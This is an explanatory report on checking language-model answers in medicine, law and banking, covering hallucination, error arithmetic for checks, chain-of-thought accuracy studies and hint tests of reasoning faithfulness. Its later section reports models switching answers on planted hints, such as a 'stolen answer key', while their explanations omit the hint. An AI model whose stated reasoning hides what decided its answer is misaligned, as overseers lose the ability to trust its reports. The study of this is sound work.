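# Checking Language Model Answers in Regulated Work: Step-by-Step Reasoning, External Sources and Comparison Across Models

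## What the three checks are and how to score a check

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. Doctors use them to look up doses, lawyers to find precedents, bank staff to summarise credit files, and drug companies to draft documents for regulators. Their answers are often correct, but the false ones read just as fluently, so people responsible for the result check the answers before relying on them. Three checks are common: asking the model to show its reasoning, comparing the answer with an outside source, and asking several models the same question.

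### How a fluent answer can be false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can get different answers. Developers set the model's internal numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model, often using people's ratings of its answers, so that it gives useful replies instead of only continuing the text.

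This procedure does not look up whether a statement is true. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops just before the year. The preceding words are enough for the model to predict "1776". When they are not enough, the model still produces a next word, and the sentence still reads well. The result is usually called a hallucination, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines, following a dictionary, as a plausible but false or misleading response.

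*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a model fresh from pre-training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Post-training could in principle teach the model to write "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to compare models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point more on average than a blank. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

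Newer models do better, though how much better depends on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a hard test of factual recall in fields that include health, law and business, the most accurate model in late 2026 was Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% of questions right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%. This rate is wrong answers as a share of responses that were not fully correct, including refusals, rather than of all responses. When Argon did not produce the right answer, it nearly always declined or answered in part.

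### One question, three checks

Suppose a doctor in the European Union asks a model for the maximum daily dose of metformin, a common diabetes drug, for a patient whose glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys clean the blood, is 38 ml a minute. The model answers 2,000 mg, but the right answer is 1,000 mg. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed the question in 2016, and the French drug journal Prescrire gives the resulting limits: 2,000 mg a day at a GFR of 45 to 59, 1,000 mg at 30 to 44, and no metformin below 30.

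The doctor can ask the model how it arrived at that answer. This check is supposed to show that the answer follows from steps a person can inspect. The model's explanation, or stated reasoning, might be that a GFR of 38 is a moderate reduction and the limit for a moderate reduction is 2,000 mg, so the limit here is 2,000 mg. The slip is that "moderate" covers two bands with different limits. A reader who remembers this will catch it, but the explanation sounds fine, and a reader in a hurry may miss it.

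The doctor can also open the European product information and find 1,000 mg. Comparison with a source is meant to show support, which means that an authority outside the model states the same thing as the answer. The authority has to be the right one. In the United States, the FDA (2016) advised against starting metformin at a GFR between 30 and 45, but its notice gives no maximum dose for that range, so a doctor could not use it to confirm or correct the figure of 2,000 mg.

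The third check is a panel of several different models that answer the same question without seeing one another's answers. Agreement is supposed to show that an answer isn't just one model's mistake. If two models reply 1,000 mg and one replies 2,000 mg, the doctor knows that at least one is wrong. If all three reply 2,000 mg, the doctor gets no warning, even if that dose is wrong.

Commercial products mix these checks. IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other* (2026) describes Vera, a Dutch service in which Claude drafts an answer, GPT checks its facts, Grok looks for flaws in its logic and Perplexity searches the web for sources. The later models work on text that an earlier one wrote instead of answering the question independently. The article relays the maker's claims and gives no test results.

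*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a real test close to the metformin question. Between July and September 2025, six investigators put three invented cases to six freely available chatbots. Each patient had injured kidneys and needed an antibiotic, and the investigators asked every chatbot to explain its dose. Agreement with the team's reading of the literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians. Some of the sources the chatbots cited did not exist, and the same chatbot often gave a different dose when an investigator repeated the question. In one reply, Claude set out sound equations for a toddler weighing 10 kg, then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day where the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. It also misstated the hourly dose by a factor of ten. Three cases are too few to rank the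 products, and newer models have come out since the test. But the toddler's dose is a fair example of the difficulty a checker faces, because a wrong number can come with working that looks rigorous.

### What makes a setting regulated

A setting is regulated when a law, regulator, court or professional body holds someone responsible for a wrong answer and can require evidence of how that person checked it. In medicine, Hambrick and colleagues note that the clinician remains responsible for harm even when a chatbot contributed to the decision. In law, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* cites lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research containing invented cases they had believed were real. Bank compliance officers who automate part of a credit review have to defend the process to regulators and external auditors.

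The metformin limits can serve as the example for drug manufacture. EMA's *Metformin and metformin-containing medicines* reports that the European Commission made the review's outcome legally binding in every member state in December 2016. Manufacturers had to revise their product information, and the agency asked them to monitor and report cases of lactic acidosis, a rare but dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. If a company let a model draft the new leaflet and printed 2,000 mg against the wrong band, the company would be responsible for the error in every copy.

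Hospitals and banks have to provide evidence, so they need to know, and be able to show, how many wrong answers still get past a check, whereas a private user may be content to feel reassured.

### Improving answers and sorting them

People use the word "check" both for methods that improve an answer and for methods that sort answers without changing them. Sorting determines whether to accept an answer or escalate it, which means passing it to a person.

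Each of the three checks can be used to improve an answer or to sort answers into those to accept and those to reject. Telling the model to write out its steps before it names a dose may change the dose, while a doctor who reads the steps afterwards can use them to decide whether to reject the answer. The doctor can also paste the product information into the question to try to improve the answer, or compare the finished answer with it to decide whether to accept it. With a panel of models, the doctor can adopt the most common answer or ring the pharmacist if the models disagree. Some designs combine the checks to improve the answer. Sanwal (2025), in *Layered Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, proposes checking each reasoning step with a database or an expert and having the model revise that step before continuing.

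Evidence that a method makes answers more accurate is not evidence that it can sort them for review, or vice versa. A method that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% still leaves 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, and doesn't show which ones they are. Sorting answers doesn't correct them, and it helps only if the wrong ones end up in the pile that a person looks at.

A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that nine in ten answers given at 90% are correct. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for sorting, which requires right answers to rank above wrong ones. For example, a model that gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 100 wrong ones. If it instead gave 30% to every right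 answer and 20% to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated but would sort them perfectly.

### Three numbers for a check

Three numbers describe how well a check separates wrong answers from right ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. The residual error is the share of wrong answers among those it lets through. This is the number that matters to a patient or a client, who receives only the answers that passed.

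Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A check flags 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, so its detection rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 5% (45 out of 900). The other 895 answers pass, and 40 of them are wrong. The residual error is therefore 4.5% (40 out of 895), compared with 10% with no check.

Now give the same check a better model, one that is wrong only 2% of the time.

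| | 10% wrong at the start | 2% wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Answers that pass | 895 | 939 |
| Wrong answers among those that pass | 40 | 8 |
| Residual error | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 43% | 80% |

The residual error is much lower when the model's error rate is 2% than when it is 10%, but mostly because the model makes fewer errors. The check removes 60 errors at 10% and 12 at 2%. Reviewers read fewer than two flagged answers for each real error at 10%, but about five at 2%, where four out of five flags are false alarms.

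In general, if *e* is the share of wrong answers at the start, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) / (*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)).

The formula is easier to use as odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which here is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, whatever the starting error. A check that flags 60% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones has a multiplier of 1, so the residual error stays at 10% even though the detection rate is the same as before. A detection rate quoted without a false-alarm rate therefore means very little. A demanding target also requires a very good check. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% with the false-alarm rate still at 5% would mean raising the detection rate from 60% to about 91%.

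Researchers report the same quantities under other names. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses coverage (the share of answers accepted), selective accuracy (the share of accepted answers that are right) and the reduction in accepted errors. In the first case above, these are 89.5%, 95.5% and 60%. The residual error is 4.5%, so the same check can be described as "60% fewer errors" or "one accepted answer in 22 is wrong", and the first description sounds much better.

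Researchers who study judge models, which are models that assess answers, call the detection rate specificity and call one minus the false-alarm rate sensitivity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. By the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), that judge will pass 84% of the answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time. The pass rate understates the first model's accuracy and overstates the second's, so a firm cannot treat it as a measure of accuracy. The firm can, however, estimate accuracy from the pass rate once it knows the judge's two error rates.

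Measuring those rates requires a set of cases whose right answers are already known, including some with nothing wrong. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a set for *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, which tests how well models review the treatment of kidney patients. The set has 75 invented cases with a missing therapy, which give the detection rate, and 25 decoys with nothing wrong, which give the false-alarm rate. The residual error also depends on the error rate in actual use. The set cannot supply that rate, because three-quarters of its cases contain omissions, a higher share than on any real ward.

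An organisation can also choose the cut-off by deciding what error rate it will accept among the answers that pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one procedure. It takes a sample of answers already marked right or wrong, estimates the error rate among those that would pass at each cut-off, and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the most permissive cut-off at which the total stays within the accepted rate. The guarantee that errors stay within that rate holds for questions like those in the sample.

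Both the share of errors a check catches and the error rate before checking can vary in practice. The 2% column assumes that the check still catches 60% of errors. If a better model makes fewer easy mistakes but still makes the subtle ones, that share may well fall. At 30%, the residual error would be 1.5% instead of 0.9%. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) scored 1,600 answers from 2024 chatbot models about the medication of 100 elderly hospital patients. For three of the four chatbots, answer quality fell as the patients' kidney function got worse. If 30% of answers were wrong for the patients with the worst kidney function, a check that catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would leave a residual error of 15% for that group, even if the hospital's average were much lower.

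## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning make answers more accurate?

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. It makes answers much more accurate on calculations and multi-step logic problems. It has little effect on many other tasks, and it made most models slightly worse in the largest test on patient records.

### How written steps help and how they hurt

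Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram every eight hours, from a liquid with 50 mg in each millilitre. A model that answers directly has to produce the daily volume, 16.2 ml, without any working. A model that writes steps can calculate 15 × 18 = 270 mg per dose, then 270 ÷ 50 = 5.4 ml per dose, then 3 × 5.4 = 16.2 ml per day. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so once "270" is there, it only has to divide by 50. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes the aim as making every step so easy that it needs no reasoning of its own.

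Errors carry forward in the same way. If the model writes 15 × 18 = 280 instead of 270, it will arrive at 16.8 ml a day even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct. A longer chain also has more steps that could go wrong. If each step is right 98% of the time and the model never corrects itself, three steps lead to the right answer about 94% of the time, ten steps 82% and thirty steps 55%. On these assumptions, writing three steps makes a model much more accurate if it gets the dose right 60% of the time when it answers directly, but less accurate if it is already right 97% of the time.

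Models sometimes correct a mistake in earlier reasoning steps. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school maths problems, once intact and once with a planted error, and asked them to finish. They used 100 problems for each type of error. A wrong calculation cut accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fell from 80% to 22%, GPT-4o-mini from 98% to 73% and GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no loss. In one problem, the planted step was 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash labelled the planted figure a typo and recalculated it.

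Switching units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered accuracy by about 9 points on average and by 8 points for GPT-5.2. Some of that drop may be a scoring problem, because many questions didn't specify a unit. Irrelevant extra steps barely reduced accuracy. Some of the planted calculation errors were crude (one was 9 × 4 = 15). A model's own errors are probably harder to spot, so the larger models may be worse at catching them than these results suggest.

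*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how likely the final answer was after each reasoning step. Among wrong responses, the answer was fixed from the start in only 1–3% for models without built-in reasoning and 12.4% for a model with it. Most wrong answers therefore became fixed while the model was writing, although a direct answer to the same question might also have been wrong.

### From a prompting technique to built-in reasoning

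Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) popularised the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples before a maths question and compared examples that showed the steps with examples that gave only the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, including the steps raised the accuracy of the largest version of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to Romanov and Niederer (2025) in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a review for life scientists. They also list a rise from 17.7% to 78.7% on another arithmetic set, where the prompt contained an instruction to reason in steps but no worked examples.

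Even in 2022, the gains had limits. Wei and colleagues saw them only in models with roughly 100 billion or more parameters (the internal numbers set during training). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and were less accurate than when they answered directly. On problems that needed only one step, accuracy changed very little or fell.

The same team tried to find out why the steps helped. Having the model print a row of dots before answering didn't help, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Having it answer first and write the steps afterwards didn't help either. A doctor who asks for the reasoning after reading an answer may learn something from it, but the reasoning comes too late to improve that answer.

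Since then, developers have trained models to write long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the user asks for it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example of these reasoning models. Many newer ones have an "effort" setting that controls how much they reason. A user who tells such a model to "think step by step" is asking for a written analysis on top of the reasoning it already does.

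Some of these models rarely answer correctly when the prompt forbids steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) asked Kimi-K2.5 to label texts as positive or negative and give only the label, and it was right 3% of the time. Stricter format instructions made no difference, and the paper concludes that the model can't produce correct answers without its steps. But guessing should get about half of such labels right, so a score of 3% suggests that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer, rather than that it reasoned badly.

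### Ninety-five models on patient records

The most extensive evidence from medicine weighs against asking for step-by-step reasoning. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, built from health records, case reports and online consultations. The eight types of task included classifying a text by diagnosis, picking out drugs or events, assigning medical codes, answering questions and summarising. Every model did every task with two prompts. One asked for only the answer, in a set format, and the other asked for a step-by-step solution with detailed analysis before the answer. The score, from 0 to 100, depended only on the final answer.

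Scores fell for 82 of the 95 models when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o dropped 3.5 points, from 44.2 to 40.7, and DeepSeek-R1 dropped 2.1, from 44.2 to 42.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest score with direct answers, lost 1.6. The other 13 models gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points, ten of them less than one point. Wu and colleagues then retested four models with four other wordings of the direct and step-by-step prompts. All four still lost 2 to 3 points on average, so the wording of one prompt doesn't explain the result.

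The paper reports that stronger models lost a smaller share of their score, 5.8% for the top fifth compared with 9.9% for the bottom fifth. But the stronger models started with much higher scores. In points, the paper's model-by-model results average to a loss of about 2.4 for the strongest fifth and 1.7 for the weakest, so a hospital that buys a stronger model may not see a smaller drop.

The researchers also sorted the answers of four models by the length of the written reasoning. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% where it wrote least to 15% where it wrote most. The accuracy of direct answers to the same questions fell much less, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the loss. However, the researchers didn't control the length of the reasoning. A model may write most when its reasoning is already going wrong, in which case shorter reasoning wouldn't necessarily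 be more accurate.

Another analysis compared the concepts in the reasoning with those in the patient's record, using software that recognises medical terms. When the two overlapped more, scores were higher and writing out steps lowered them less. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count.

Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to classify the faults in four models' reasoning on three hard tasks that involved predicting death and diagnosing disease. o3 flagged false or unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and in 23% to 28% of the other three models'. In some cases, a model treated a patient's past illness as current. A clinician reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the flags of each kind, but that agreement doesn't show how many faults o3 missed.

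### Is reasoning to blame?

Much of the test involved finding and labelling information, such as picking a drug name out of a note or matching a diagnosis to a code. This takes little reasoning, so writing out steps adds text without making the task easier. The scoring may also have favoured direct answers. *BRIDGE* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the tasks, scores question answering and summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A correct answer in different words loses points, and a model may well phrase its answer differently after writing a long analysis. An average over 87 tasks can't show whether scores rose or fell on the few that need real reasoning.

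Some of the loss may come from answers that the scoring scripts couldn't read. A hospital can fix that problem with better software, which wouldn't correct wrong answers. For the analysis of medical concepts, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time under the step-by-step prompt, which suggests that others did not. If a model with a score of 44 gave unreadable answers to 8% of the questions and otherwise did as well as before, its score would fall to about 40.5. That drop is as large as GPT-4o's, although nothing indicates that GPT-4o had this problem.

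Reasoning models complicate the comparison further, because they reason under the direct prompt too. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are useful here because they have a reasoning mode that the user can turn on or off. These are the scores for five of them in the test by Wu and colleagues:

| Model | Mode off, direct prompt | Mode off, steps prompt | Mode on, direct prompt | Mode on, steps prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
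| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the direct prompt, turning on the reasoning mode raised the score at all eight model sizes in the study, by about 2 to 6 points. Asking for written steps as well then lowered it at seven of the eight. So reasoning helped these models with clinical text, and the drop came from the request for a written analysis in the reply. The study's title, which attributes the harm to chain of thought in general, is too broad for this part of its data. It is unclear why the extra request lowers scores. It may be partly because the built-in reasoning comes before the reply and doesn't change its format, but the study didn't test that.

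### Where steps raise accuracy

Another medical study, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), found a large benefit. It used Med-HALT, a set of questions meant to provoke hallucinations. Some suggest an answer that may be wrong, some have no correct option, and some are nonsense that the model should recognise. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%, so its error rate fell from 12.4% to under 3%.

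The kind of task probably explains much of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues. A short multiple-choice exam question lets the model test each option before choosing, while finding or labelling something in a long, untidy patient note mostly tests reading. Romanov and Niederer's review also lists a rise from 58.4% to 72.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but that method combined step-by-step reasoning with worked examples and a vote over several answers, so the steps account for only part of the rise.

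The same divide appears outside medicine. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between direct and step-by-step answers from 110 papers. Step-by-step reasoning added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracing a path through a network, 12.3 in maths and 6.9 in logic. In all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 56.1 without it.

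Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions themselves. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on reading comprehension, including questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. On MMLU, a broad exam that covers dozens of subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. However, a task on legal arguments, which takes a good deal of reasoning, was among the few outside maths and logic where the published papers reported large gains.

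On some of the tasks behind these averages, step-by-step reasoning makes answers much less accurate. Romanov and Niederer cite a loss of 36.3% for o1-preview on a group of cognitive tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report that steps raised the average over 25 tasks from 46% to 69% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. However, the models did worse with steps on some of those tasks.

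### Current models and effort settings

Studies of current models tend to vary the effort setting instead of the prompt. The effect can still be large in logic. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles built from chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations. Moving from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points, and medium and high effort gave nearly perfect results on chains of length up to 1,024. On chains twice as long, the model performed worse even at high effort. GPT-5.4 solved 94% of the puzzles in their original form but only 65% in an equivalent form.

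*Argo-Bench* (2026) is closer to a bank's work, testing models on company data tasks that include compliance and forecasting. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from low to medium effort added 17 points to its score, but the next two increases in effort added only 5.9 and 4.0. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 8.6 points from low to medium and nothing measurable after that. These figures combine all domains, so they don't show how much compliance work gained. The models also query databases as they work, so higher effort may mean more lookups as well as more reasoning.

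The benefit depends on the model as well as the task. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Qwen3.8 scored low despite reasoning at length.

Reasoning effort makes little difference when a task calls for a single judgement. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a task similar to assigning a code to a phrase in a medical record. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 93.7% to 94.6%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 92.2% to 91.8%.

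The evidence from law is thinner. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared the justifications that models wrote for Romanian bills with the official ones. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5-chat, which isn't one, both scored 4.63 for overall closeness. GPT-5-mini covered more of the official arguments (4.64 against 4.37), which would help a lawyer worried about omissions. Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

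Reasoning ought to help with contracts and statutes whose exceptions have exceptions of their own, but *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested only 11 such cases, too few to show whether it does. Earlier versions of the paper seemed to show a benefit, because GPT-5.4 got only 7 of the 11 right at low effort. In a rerun, the model got all 11 right, and the paper now attributes the first result to a probable fault in the test software.

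### Tasks on which to expect a gain

Step-by-step reasoning is likely to improve accuracy when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can work out from the information it has. Examples include calculating a dose from a child's weight and converting it to a volume, comparing a borrower's repayments with their income at several interest rates, and working out whether a legal deadline has passed when part of the period doesn't count. Steps can help more when the task is harder to answer in one go.

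Asking for step-by-step reasoning is unlikely to improve accuracy when the answer is a single fact or label, such as the drug named in a note or the code for a diagnosis. The metformin question from the previous section is mostly like this, because the model has to recall the dose limit for the patient's band. Writing out the steps won't correct a limit that the model recalls wrongly.

Many real tasks combine the two, such as finding a patient's weight in a long record and then calculating a dose from it. An early mistake carries forward, so it makes sense to extract the weight and check it against the record before calculating the dose. Sprague and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning mainly helps a model carry out a calculation, and that accuracy was higher still when the model wrote a formal plan and a separate program executed it. For a dose, the model can set out the formula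 and a calculator can do the multiplication.

A reasoning model will usually work through such problems step by step without being asked. An organisation that wants written steps for its files can test the model on a set of cases with known answers, with and without the request for steps, to see whether the request reduces accuracy and by how much. It should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

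## Does the stated reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A model's explanation can leave out something that decided its answer, and a reader usually can't tell from the text. Written reasoning is more informative when the model couldn't have done the task without it, as in a long calculation.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

Stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that influenced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, under which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, and from correctness, which concerns the answer itself. A correct answer can come with a convincing explanation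 that isn't faithful.

The metformin patient with a GFR of 38 has a limit of 1,000 mg a day. Suppose the doctor adds "my colleague thinks it's 1,000 mg" to the question, and the model replies 1,000 mg, explaining that this is the limit for a GFR of 30 to 44. If the model replies 2,000 mg when the doctor leaves out the remark, then the colleague's opinion decided the first answer, and the explanation doesn't mention it. If the colleague is wrong about another dose, the model may well repeat the error with an equally convincing explanation. Conversely, a model that wrongly replies 2,000 mg, and explains that it treats every "moderate" reduction in kidney function alike, may be accurately describing how it reached its answer.

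Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as showing how it reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

A model's stated reasoning can differ from how it reached the answer because it does a lot of computation before it writes each token. Asked for the currency of the country where Kyoto is, it can work out "Japan" internally and write only "yen". *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such internal steps, describes studies in which early layers of the model identify the intermediate fact and later layers use it. It also describes shortcuts, where the model goes from the question to the answer without the intermediate fact. In one study, performance fell by nearly a factor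 of three when researchers removed the shortcuts. A model can therefore settle on an answer before it writes any explanation, and then write an explanation that fits the answer.

### The hint test

Researchers have no direct way to read a model's reasoning process, so they change something and see what happens to the answer. The most common method is the hint test:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
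2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moved to C.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

If the professor's opinion changed the answer but the explanation covers only chemistry, the explanation omits the deciding factor. Planted hints are artificial, but ordinary prompts contain similar material. A referral letter includes a suspected diagnosis, and a client's email often shows which conclusion the client wants.

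Later studies followed the approach of Turpin and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Lanham and colleagues, the prompt in that experiment contained worked examples biased towards certain answers. The model's answers followed the bias, but its explanations gave other reasons.

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

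Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 hard science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out that a test that adds a hint to the right answer on the second attempt would count such switches as silent use of the hint. Accidental switches therefore make explanations look less faithful than they are. Anthropic, which develops Claude, later corrected for guessing, but METR notes that the correction assumes the model guesses evenly among all the options. A model that has ruled out two of them will pick the right one more often than the correction assumes.

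### Twelve models and six kinds of hint

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from the MMLU exam and 198 in graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint only changed the order of the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs.

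A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the reasoning in each of those runs acknowledged its dependence on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of them overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model acknowledged the hint more often than the older one, but that is only two comparisons.

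Young also scored the runs a second way, by searching the reasoning for keywords such as "professor" and counting any match. Three other judge models then assessed the runs without a match.

| What the hint claimed | Answers moved | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
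| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give results 43 points apart on the professor hint because they count different things. A model might write "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then arrive at C. The keyword search counts that as acknowledgment. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view, and the quoted sentence suggests that it didn't.

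Young warns that the choice of method shifts the results by 12.9 points, the gap between the two overall averages of 69.7% and 82.6%. Single models shift by much more. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with Claude as the judge, ranking seventh, and 98.9% with the second method, ranking first. These figures don't support Young's claim that the ranking of models stays stable across the two methods.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the 39% in the test by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the difference may come from his more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and his judge's broader criterion. A hospital comparing suppliers on faithfulness would therefore have to test them with the same hints and scoring. The rate for the "earlier conversation" hint needs extra caution because that hint changed only 11% of the answers,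 so accidental switches probably make up a larger share of those cases than they do for the other hints.

Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts, which the models write before they reply, but in only about 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%; for DeepSeek-R1, they were 95.5% and 72.5%.

Young interprets the gap as suppression by the models. A simpler possible explanation is that his prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the thinking, including the hint. Keyword counts are also a rough measure, as the professor hint shows. Whatever the cause, an organisation that saves only the replies will lose most of the references to hints.

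Helpful hints may be especially hard to trace. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor has little reason to investigate a right answer that came from an unacknowledged hint, but the same process may give a wrong answer when the next hint is wrong.

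### Omission, and asking for disclosure

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model computes in parallel across many layers, so any explanation in ordinary sentences has to leave out part of the computation. They applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had failed the hint test, and in some models more than half of those explanations passed.

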